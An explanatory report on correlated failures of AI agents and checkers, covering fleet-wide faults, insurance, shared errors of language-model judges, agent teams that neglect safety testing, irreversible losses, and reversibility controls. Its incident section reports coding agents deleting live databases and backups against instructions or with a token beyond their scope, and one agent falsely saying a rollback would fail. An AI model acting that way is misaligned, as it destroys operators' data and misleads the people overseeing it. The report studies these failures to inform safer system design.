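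The floor exists only if one fault can reach a fixed share of the fleet, however large the fleet is. This is plausible for agents that use the same model and receive updates at the same time, but less plausible if their tools, instructions and permissions differ enough that a fault stops only some of them. Nagaraj and Lee leave it to others to estimate how often such faults occur, so their theorem gives a reason to look for shared causes but does not estimate the risk from them.

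Contagion is a second route to mass failure. One compromised agent may pass bad data or malicious instructions to others that depend on it. If each compromised agent compromises 0.5 others on average, each initial failure leads to an average of two failures, including itself. At 0.9, the average is ten. Above one, the failure can spread through much of the fleet. Contagion raises both the average number of failures and how much that number varies. Dividing the fleet into separate groups can stop it, but Nagaraj and Lee warn that a compromised agent might also persuade its peers through ordinary messages, which a technical barrier may let through. If agents defer to one another more under stress, they can also fail together without any shared fault.

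Attackers have a reason to prefer large fleets of agents, because finding a way to subvert a model may take the same effort whether 100 or 100,000 agents use it, while the potential gain grows with the number of agents. Nagaraj and Lee also argue that companies acting alone will spend too little on prevention, because part of the benefit goes to others whom a failure would have affected.

They conclude that only prevention or less dependence on one model can lower the floor. Suppose the company runs half its agents on a second model with its own separate faults. It then loses 500 agents on about two days in 1,000, instead of all 1,000 agents on one day in 1,000. The average is still one agent failure a day, but if harm grows with the square of simultaneous failures, expected daily harm halves from 1,000 to 500.

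The second model may be less reliable, though. If it fails three times as often as the first, splitting the fleet doubles the average number of failures and brings the squared harm back to 1,000. Where harm grows with the square of the number of failures, the split is worthwhile if the second model fails less than three times as often as the first. Where harm is proportional to the number of failures, any second model with a higher failure rate makes things worse. The calculation also assumes that the two models' faults are unrelated, which may be false for the same reasons that a model checking another can miss its errors.

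### Simultaneous losses and insurance

Insurance works best when claims are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 AI policies, each with a 0.1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. Expected claims are $1 million a year, or $1,000 per policy, whether or not the losses are correlated. If the losses are independent, a $10 million reserve would fall short in only about one year in 100 million. But if they all share a single cause, every policyholder claims in the same year, once in 1,000 years on average, and the insurer needs $1 billion to pay them.

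If holding that money costs the insurer 5% a year, the reserve adds $500 to the price of each policy in the first case and $50,000 in the second. The product model gives the right average in both cases, but a price based on it would be far too low to cover the reserve the insurer needs to pay its claims in the bad year.

Many insurers have tried to limit their exposure to AI during 2026. In April, *Silent alarm* (Insurance News, 2026) described them as moving to shut down that exposure. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) found that they appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk from policies. By September, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) had proposed four government measures to help build a US market for AI insurance. The withdrawal alone is weak evidence that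 insurers expect AI losses to be correlated. The danger of simultaneous claims would be a good reason to withdraw, but insurers could also withdraw because the record of past losses is short or because it is unclear who is liable.

Some insurers may already be carrying this risk without pricing it. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that policies often do not mention AI, which could lead to disputes over cyber, professional liability and third-party claims. One faulty model could then lead to claims of all three kinds at once, and an insurer that counted only its AI policies would underestimate its possible losses in a day.

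Excluding AI from coverage altogether also has drawbacks. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" and asked for a more nuanced approach (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). An insurer could, for instance, cover AI losses but cap its total payment for any one cause. With a cap of $50 million, the insurer in the example would need a twentieth of the capital, but in the bad year each of its 1,000 customers would receive $50,000 toward a $1 million loss.

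## Why a second checker may miss the same error

Unlike correlation between failures in a fleet, correlation between two checkers changes the average number of failures, because an error gets through only if both checkers miss it. Suppose two people review every refund at the shop, and each misses 1% of the wrong ones. If their misses are independent, both miss 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the wrong refunds, or one in 10,000. If they tend to miss the same ones, the true figure can be up to 100 times as high, and a product model that uses 0.01% will understate expected harm by the same factor.

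### Why separate reviewers miss the same cases

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how far the true figure departs from the hoped-for one. They were studying programs that different people write for the same job, but the argument works for reviewers too. Some wrong refunds are harder to spot than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer misses a particular wrong refund. Two reviewers who work separately both miss it with probability θ². Averaging θ² over all wrong refunds gives the joint miss rate, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

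joint miss rate = p² + Var(θ)

Here p, the average of θ, is one reviewer's overall miss rate. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from case to case, and it is zero only if every wrong refund is equally hard to spot. If some are harder to spot than others, two reviewers will miss the same refunds more often than independence predicts, even if they have never met.

In every row of this table, one reviewer alone misses 1% of wrong refunds:

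| Which wrong refunds are hard to spot | Both reviewers miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| All equally: a reviewer misses each with a 1% chance | 0.01% | 99% |
| 10% of them: a reviewer misses each with a 10% chance | 0.1% | 90% |
| 2% of them: a reviewer misses each with a 50% chance | 0.5% | 50% |
| 1% of them: every reviewer always misses them | 1% | 0% |

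In the last row, the joint miss rate is 100 times what it would be if the reviewers' errors were independent, and the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. In the third row, adding reviewers helps only slowly, because each one halves what gets through. Five reviewers would still miss 0.06% of wrong refunds, compared with one in 10 billion if their errors were independent.

A majority vote can even increase the error rate on hard cases. If three checkers each independently miss a case 60% of the time, the majority misses it about 65% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee warned that several programs with the same fault can outvote the correct ones.

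The shop can find out which row it is in by planting wrong refunds, collecting the ones the first reviewer misses, and counting how many of them the second catches. Testing the second reviewer on all the planted refunds would not help, because the result would be 99% in every row.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the versions vote on each output. The method was expensive, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that interest has returned because language models have made extra versions cheap. The very high reliability that N-version programming promised depended on the versions failing independently.

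Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

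The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 700 per million. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the number expected if the versions had failed independently (about 126), and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs.

Some of the shared mistakes were natural. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those angles. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so distance alone did not make the versions independent.

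Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of the method, and several former students disputed the result. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, quote their main objections, which were that the programming process was too casual, the problem was too small, and the testing was inadequate. The critics also cited their own later study, in which identical faults were rare.

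Knight and Leveson replied that versions with different faults can still fail on the same input, as many of theirs had, so counting identical faults cannot show whether versions fail independently. Their best evidence was a NASA-led project that one of the critics had worked on. Its results, from 20 versions, also rejected independence.

Extra versions can still improve reliability, and neither experiment showed otherwise. When Knight and Leveson had three versions vote, the average failure rate fell from about 700 to about 40 per million, a factor of about 17. Their data imply that if the versions had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about one per million, a factor of more than 600. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, concludes that using different versions clearly improves reliability, but that experts disagree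 about how much and nobody can simply assume independence. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that no experiment could confirm independence at the level of reliability that aircraft need.

### Shared errors among language models

Researchers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and many hope that the two will make different errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two public leaderboards. On the first, 71 models had each answered 14,042 questions with four choices. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On the second, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten choices, the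 figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

A checker that solves the problem itself and compares answers notices an error only if the two answers differ. When both models are wrong, it would notice 67% of errors if the models chose among the wrong answers at random, but only 40% at the rate of agreement measured on the first leaderboard.

Kim and colleagues found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers allowed for the other factors. So although better models make fewer mistakes, a second model may be less likely to expose the ones that remain. Models from different companies can also share errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong,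 although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also used single models as judges, with each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated less accurate models, because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known answers from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

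The models might have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as likely leaks because all three models were right and more than 95% confident. The average correlation on the other 414 questions was 0.78, close to the 0.77 for the full set. This filter would not catch an answer that leaked to only one or two of the models.

More seriously, this measure counts bad luck as error. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, though neither has made a mistake. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

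Copies of a single model give particularly poor second opinions. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, bet against one another on which of two answers was right. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which by the effective-number formula makes the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%). Markets with 5, 20 and 40 copies did no better.

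Models from different families had an average correlation of 0.40, which would make ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of the same model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference training, which trains a model to favor the better-liked of two answers. In one model family, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which may exaggerate the correlation. The researchers tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters.

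### Whether the models agree too much

Models that fail on the same hard questions look alike even if they have nothing else in common. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that any claim of excess agreement therefore depends on what the analyst means by independence. They reanalyzed the two leaderboards, giving each answer choice its own difficulty so that a tempting wrong answer counted as hard to reject. On the first leaderboard, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

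The result also depends on which models and questions the analyst includes. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, the models seemed independent because the calculation attributed their shared mistakes to the difficulty of the questions. The similarity among them became visible once the analysis included other companies' models, which did not always fail on the same questions. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any amount of agreement.

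This objection affects the explanation for why models fail together, but not how often they do. Eckhardt and Lee's variance term is itself a measure of difficulty. A wrong refund costs the shop the same amount whether two models miss it because it is hard to spot or because they had the same training. The 60% agreement on wrong answers is therefore still a valid measurement of those models on those questions. Begin and colleagues' comparisons also hold up fairly well, because they used the same kind of questions before and after preference training.

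There is also still some evidence that models are similar in ways difficulty doesn't explain. On the second leaderboard, Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models that seemed to reflect who had made them and which family they belonged to, rather than which subjects they were good at. The first leaderboard no longer supports a conclusion either way. Its models may be nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may all be so alike that the similarity can't be detected from the data.

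The shop needs to know why both models miss the same errors before it can choose a remedy. If the cause is shared training, a checker from another developer should help. If some refunds are hard for every model, the shop needs a person or a different kind of check. It also has to measure how often both models fail together on its own refunds, since a leaderboard has a different mix of easy and hard cases.

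### Agents that leave the checking to others

The calculations so far assume that a checker's miss rate stays the same when another checker is present, but in a team of AI agents it can rise. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same jobs. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

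One job was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to trade safety against cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second job, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so results on one job were a poor guide to results on the other.

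On the sepsis job, teams tested the finished software less often, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they discovered. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help when others are present. The explanation is less certain than the gap. Another Claude model labeled the agents' behavior with access to each run's outcome, though it had to quote evidence for its labels. On the recommender job, the three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

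Adding reviewers did not reliably help, whether they were extra agents, the other programmers or the manager, and neither did telling them to focus on safety. The earlier paper *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that well-behaved agents failed to correct badly behaved ones.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, and to put one programmer in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's code. On the sepsis job, this brought teams back to the level of single agents. On the recommender job, it nearly did so for every model but one. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other companies' agents may respond differently.

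Two reviewers with no blind spots in common can still catch no more errors than one if each checks less carefully because of the other. If each would miss 1% of errors alone but misses 10% when relying on the other, together they miss 10% × 10% = 1%, the same as one careful reviewer. Automation bias can make human reviewers less careful in the same way.

### When a second checker still helps

A second checker is most useful if it finds different cases hard. For two checkers with different miss rates, the formula becomes

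joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is zero if the cases that are hard for one checker are no harder than usual for the other, and negative if they are easier. A weak checker can therefore be the better choice as a second check. In the third row of the table, a reviewer misses half of the hardest 2% of wrong refunds. Adding a second reviewer of the same kind leaves 0.5% of wrong refunds undetected. Adding a crude check that misses 10% of wrong refunds of every kind leaves only 0.1%, even though the crude check on its own misses ten times as many as the reviewer. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues similarly show in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the value of combining several ways of finding software faults depends on how closely their results are linked, as well as on how good each one is.

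For the shop, a simple program that matches refunds against payment records is a different method, because a customer's persuasive message has no effect on it. A second language model that reads the same message is much closer to a copy of the first.

Checkers that use different methods may still miss the same error if they rely on the same information. If a thief has taken over a customer's account, every checker that relies on the account's details may approve a refund the thief requests. A phone call to the number the customer gave years ago could expose the fraud.

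*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how far training can make models err on different cases. Its theorems cover models that sort cases into two classes, and the measure is how often all k models get the same case wrong. If each model is trained on a separate sample and has probability q of getting a case wrong, their errors are independent and all k get it wrong with probability q^k, but this takes k times as much data. When data is limited, training two models on separate halves makes each weaker, yet they may still fail together less often than one model trained on all the data fails alone.

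Retraining on the same data with new random choices can also help, if errors come from chance in the training process and not from gaps in the data. The guarantee requires a stable training method: with the same random choices, two different samples must lead to the same answer on a given case with probability at least 1 − ρ. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of samples, the chance that all k models are wrong is at most

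(2q + √ρ)^k

If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, three models would all be wrong at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of samples.

Retraining on the same data cannot make up for missing examples. Suppose one refund in 10,000 involves a certain kind of fraud. A sample of 10,000 refunds has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and every model trained on such a sample may miss that fraud. Reducing the chance of having no example to 1% takes a sample of about 46,000 refunds. Many language models share pretrained components, a case that Cohen and colleagues leave to future work.

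Fixed rules outside the models offer another kind of protection. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. Two programs on separate processors control the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310's wings. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects, and backup procedures let the crew land safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Such a rule needs a safe fallback, and it does nothing when both programs make the same mistake.

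A fixed limit works even when both checkers miss the error, because it does not depend on anyone recognizing it. If the payment system blocks every refund above $1,000 until a manager signs it, a forged receipt that both models accept still cannot trigger a $5,000 refund on its own. The limit does not stop wrong refunds of $1,000 or less, so the shop still needs good checkers for those.

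## When a loss cannot be undone

A limit on each refund keeps the shop's losses small enough to recover from. No later action or payment can repair an irreversible loss, such as the deletion of records that have no other copy, or a loss so large that the business closes. The product model needs a further correction for such losses, because multiplying by the number of planned actions is correct only if the work continues after a loss.

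Suppose an agent earns $100 with every action, and each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $500,000 loss. The losses average $50 per action, so the average net gain is $50. If the business can keep operating after each loss, 20,000 actions earn $1 million on average.

Now suppose the first such loss closes the business. The chance of getting through all 20,000 actions is (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000, or 13.5%. Action number k takes place only if the k − 1 actions before it went well, which has probability (1 − p)^(k − 1), where p is the chance of a loss on each action. Adding up these probabilities for n planned actions gives the average number that the agent actually takes:

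(1 − (1 − p)^n) / p

On average, the business takes about 8,647 of the 20,000 planned actions. At $50 each, the average yield is about $432,000, less than half of $1 million. The average gain per action is still exactly $50, but multiplying it by 20,000 overstates the yield because the business may close before taking them all. Planning a longer operation hardly helps. Even with no planned end, the business takes 10,000 actions on average before it closes, so the average yield cannot exceed $500,000.

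| What happens | Probability | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before action 5,000 | 39% | Down by as much as $500,000 |
| Loss at action 5,000 or later | 47% | Between zero and a $1.5 million profit |
| No loss | 13.5% | $2 million profit |

If the business could carry on after each loss, only about 5% of such businesses would end up losing money.

Multiplying the average gain per action by the planned number of actions can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 per action and halves the chance of the loss. It saves an average of only $25 per action, so it lowers the average gain from $50 to $45 and seems to cost the business $100,000 over 20,000 actions. But it also raises the chance that the business survives all 20,000 actions from 13.5% to 37%, and the average number of actions it completes to about 12,600. The safeguard is well worth buying because it raises the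 average yield from $432,000 to $569,000.

### Many operators and one operator

The $432,000 is an average over many imagined businesses, and a single business may end up far from it. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, the physicist Ole Peters (2019) calls a quantity ergodic if its average over many possible cases equals its average over time in one case. Wealth usually isn't ergodic, and Peters argues that economists make a basic mistake by treating it as though it were.

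Peters's example is a repeated coin toss in which heads increases a player's wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%. The average wealth of many players grows by 5% a round, because half of 50% minus half of 40% is 5%. But one head and one tail multiply a player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who gets equal numbers of each loses about 5% a round on average.

After 100 rounds, players who started with $1,000 have an average of about $131,500, but the median player has about $5. Only about 14% have more than they started with. More than half of the average comes from players who get at least 71 heads, roughly one in 62,000.

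Peters points out that an average like this describes what people get if they pool their winnings, so whether it is useful depends on who is deciding. Unlike the owner of one business, an investor who owns small stakes in 1,000 separate businesses, each with its own agent, can expect to earn close to the average, as long as the losses have no common cause.

For someone playing alone, Peters recommends choosing the option with the highest growth rate over time. When gains and losses multiply wealth, that rate is the average change in the logarithm of wealth. For the coin toss, it is about −0.05 a round, so the player should refuse. When gains and losses are fixed amounts, the growth rate is the average change in dollars. The agent's business gains and loses fixed amounts until it closes, so multiplying error rate by consequence fails only because of the closure.

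The growth-rate rule has the awkward consequence that a player whose wealth compounds should refuse any chance of ending with nothing, however small the chance and however large the gain, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In such cases, the rule is as strict as maximin, which judges each option by its worst outcome.

### What expected utility already covers

Economists replied that their standard theory does not contain this mistake. Expected utility assigns a value, called a utility, to each final outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) stress in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* that this calculation works for one person making one decision, even if nobody receives the average and the decision is never repeated.

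The theory also applies to final outcomes, which in the coin game are the possible amounts of money the player has after the last round. If the utility of money is its logarithm, the theory gives the same advice as Peters's growth rate, and Peters acknowledges that the equations can match. The dispute is then mostly about where the logarithm comes from. Peters derives it from the way wealth grows, while economists use it to describe how much a person values extra money.

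Doctor and colleagues give an example in which the growth rate ranks two options badly. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of these processes:

- Process A divides the person's wealth by 1,000 in every round, leaving less than a cent.
- Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with probability 99.99%, but has a 0.01% chance of dividing it by 10^200,000.

More than 99.9% of the time, process B leaves the person with $10 million, and almost anyone would prefer it. But process A has the higher growth rate, because B's rare disaster divides wealth by so much that it outweighs everything else in the average of the logarithms. The example is a good objection to using growth rates for a short series of decisions, since B's disaster happens only once in 10,000 rounds on average. It is an equally good objection to logarithmic utility. An economist can choose a different utility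 function, such as one that treats a millionth of a cent as no worse than a cent, but Peters's rule doesn't allow that choice.

Experimental evidence hasn't settled the matter. Peters cites a study in Copenhagen in which 18 people each made 312 choices between gambles that added or subtracted money, and another 312 between gambles that multiplied it. Everyone became more cautious when the gambles multiplied their money, as Peters's theory predicts. Doctor and colleagues suggest that people may instead have been avoiding odds they didn't understand, since multiplied gambles are harder to work out and only 10 randomly chosen rounds of each set counted toward the payment.

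The economists' main point seems right for AI agents. Expected value handles the closure of a business correctly if the analyst adds up final outcomes. The analyst can also value the safeguard correctly by counting the expected future earnings the business loses as part of the loss. At the start of the 20,000 actions, closure costs the business the $500,000 plus the $432,000 it could still expect to earn, or about $932,000.

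### The value of waiting

An irreversible action also removes the chance to decide later with better information. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the development of wild land as their example, and Claude Henry did so independently in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974). Building on the land now rules out preserving it later, while preserving it now leaves both choices open. Economists call the benefit of keeping both choices available "option value", and it exists even for someone who cares only about the average outcome.

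Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete an old archive. Deleting it now would save $300 in storage fees. There is a 10% chance that an audit next month will require the records, and losing them would then cost $2,500. The expected loss is $250, so deletion seems to be worth $50 more than keeping the archive forever.

But the agent could wait a month, pay $50 in fees, and see whether the audit happens. In the 90% of cases where it doesn't, the agent deletes the archive and saves the remaining $250. In the other 10%, it keeps the records. Waiting is worth 0.9 × $250 = $225 on average, compared with $50 for deleting now.

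The product model used the correct probability and cost for the error, but the comparison left out an option. Henry showed that this omission leads someone who replaces uncertain quantities with their averages to choose the irreversible action too often. The remedy is again a more careful expected value calculation.

Waiting is worthwhile only if useful information is likely to arrive and the drawbacks of delay are small enough. In this example, deleting immediately would be better if the month's storage cost more than about $244. Inaction can also cause irreversible harm. If an attacker is copying customer records, an agent that waits for more information before cutting the connection may allow a leak that nobody can reverse.

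Expected value can therefore account for irreversible losses if the calculation counts later losses as well as the immediate one, allows for planned actions that may never happen, and includes the option of waiting. Someone may still reject a good average because it comes with an 86.5% chance of closing the business, but that is an objection to taking the risk and needs a separate argument.

### The same error with and without a copy

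The harm from a wrong deletion depends largely on what copies survive. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly did this during a code freeze, after repeated instructions not to change anything.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway. Lemkin confirmed in a post, which LatestLY (2025) reproduced, that "the rollback did work". If Lemkin had believed the agent and given up, the loss could have become permanent.

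The next widely reported case, in April 2026, came closer to disaster. Cursor, a coding agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to manage bookings. Anthropic does not run Cursor, although Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, says it does.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that the agent deleted the company's production data and the backups on the same storage volume. According to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details failed to match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which took about nine seconds.

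At first, PocketOS seemed to have lost three months of reservations. But Railway, the company that hosted the data, also kept backups at another site for emergencies such as a fire in a data center. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that staff restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. The incident caused an outage of about 30 hours, but it could have permanently destroyed PocketOS's records.

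That same month, another Railway customer had received a much worse answer. The customer asked in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) for any surviving copy of a volume deleted on April 13, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, was immediate and permanent. The command was the same one that PocketOS's agent used, though an AI may have had nothing to do with that deletion.

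Later cases also ended very differently:

- In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.
- In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported that Claude had deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. The professor, William Baude, got the files back through the storage service Dropbox.
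- An agent reportedly wiped a finished season of television weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The show could not air and months of work were gone, which suggests that no usable copy survived.

These stories are weak evidence of how often agents delete the wrong thing or how often people recover the data, because the press reports a lost television season but usually not a file that somebody restores in a minute. They do show that an operator cannot estimate the severity of a loss from the agent's error alone.

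### Whether detection and repair can be enough

Nagaraj and Lee prove that, under certain assumptions, no amount of detection or repair can keep irreversible harm within a set limit, so an operator has to prevent some harmful actions. The limit is on expected shortfall, which here means the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions.

Suppose a share p of sessions, less than 1%, contains an irreversible loss of at least θ dollars. Even if review and repair eliminate every other loss, these sessions still make up a fraction p ÷ 1% of the worst 1%. The expected shortfall is therefore at least

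θ × p / 1%

Nagaraj and Lee illustrate the formula with a minimum loss of $50,000, a probability of about 0.594% and a limit of $2,500. The result is about $29,700, nearly 12 times the limit. In their simulation, many irreversible losses are much larger than the minimum, and the figure is about $148,000. The cheapest set of controls that meets all their limits makes about 99% of the irreversible actions impossible, although prevention costs more per unit than review or repair.

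The proof assumes that review cannot stop an irreversible action. That is true of an alarm that goes off after the money has left the account, but not of a manager who must approve a payment before the bank sends it. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review can stop some of these actions, it can partly replace prevention, and that each system needs its own argument about which actions review can stop.

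By their own figures, reviewers would have to stop about 98.3% of irreversible actions in time to keep the expected shortfall within the limit. Stopping 90% would reduce the shortfall from about $148,000 to $14,800, which is still six times the limit. Adding a second reviewer who also stops 90% would be enough only if the two rarely missed the same actions.

In Nagaraj and Lee's separate simulation with imperfect reviewers, about 0.066% of sessions end in an irreversible catastrophe, no matter how much review capacity the operator adds. That rate meets a limit of one in 1,000 sessions, but a system running a million sessions a year would have about 660 catastrophes. A per-session limit can therefore be far too loose for a heavily used system.

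Part of the disagreement is over what counts as prevention. Nagaraj and Lee include any arrangement in which the agent lacks permission for an irreversible action and a separate process has to authorize it. A manager's signature qualifies if the payment system cannot send money without it. The theorem is strongest against controls that act only after the harm, and gives much less reason to doubt an approval the agent cannot bypass.

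The theorem also treats the set of irreversible actions as fixed. Designers can often make an action reversible, as Railway did when it gave customers time to cancel deletions.

### Making actions reversible

Suppose the $500,000 loss in the earlier example comes from the agent deleting the company's records, and a working backup turns it into a $5,000 repair. The agent still makes the error once in 10,000 actions:

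| Share of deletions the company can repair | Chance of surviving 20,000 actions | Average yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | $432,000 |
| 50% | 37% | $945,000 |
| 90% | 82% | $1.71 million |
| 99% | 98% | $1.96 million |

The average yield more than quadruples without any improvement in the agent's error rate. Capping each loss has a similar effect if the cap is below the amount that would close the business.

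Delaying deletion is one way to make it reversible. Railway's Abdelwahab explains that before the PocketOS incident, customers who deleted a project or volume through the dashboard already had 48 hours to change their minds. The API had no such delay, so it did not protect agents running commands. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

A delay works only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Suppose staff are equally likely to notice a wrong deletion in any hour. If they take 12 hours on average, about 2% of wrong deletions will go unnoticed for 48 hours and become permanent. If they take 48 hours on average, about 37% will. Alerting the owner when the delay starts may therefore help more than a longer delay. Delays are less suitable when speed matters, as it does when removing a leaked password from a public website.

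Separate backups protect against mistakes that nobody notices in time, as long as the agent's action cannot affect them. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Crane, who discovered that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so one command could delete both the data and the backups. The command did not delete the copies at another site.

Backups also have to be recent and complete. A company that backs up once a day loses, on average, half a day of new records when it restores its data. If it has never practiced restoring, it may discover only after a deletion that the backup is missing something. Backups also can't undo the disclosure of a customer database, because whoever copied the data still has it.

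Withholding a permission prevents the action altogether. PocketOS's agent found an access token, a kind of password for programs, that the company had created to manage web domains. Crane says PocketOS did not know that the token could also delete live databases. Railway is now working on narrower permissions, and Replit responded to its own incident by automatically separating development databases from live ones.

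Crane argued that destructive actions should require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Having to type the volume's name would prevent some human mistakes, but an agent can do that as easily as it can send the command. An approval on the owner's phone is harder to bypass, though the owner may still approve the wrong request after hundreds of routine ones.

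When an operator withholds a permission from an agent, people have to do that work instead, and they delete the wrong things too. The operator can limit both problems by withholding only the permissions whose misuse would be hard to reverse. A coding agent may need to delete test files many times a day, but it rarely has a good reason to delete a live database and all its backups.

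## Average or worst case as the standard for high-stakes delegation

An agent's expected harm may be the wrong basis for deciding what it can do without approval, even when the operator knows that figure exactly. For example, suppose payment agent A loses $100 in 1% of its actions, while payment agent B loses $100,000 in one of every 100,000 actions. Both lose an average of $1 per action, so expected harm gives no reason to prefer either.

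### Five ways to compare the agents

Expected value ranks options by their average result. A limit on the probability of disaster instead rules out any option that is too likely to cause a loss above some size. The US Federal Aviation Administration has such a limit, with a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026).

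Banks often use a quantile, which they call value at risk. The 99.9% quantile is the smallest amount that losses stay within at least 99.9% of the time. Expected shortfall, which Nagaraj and Lee use, averages the worst outcomes. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

| Measure, per action | Agent A | Agent B | Safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1 | $1 | Neither |
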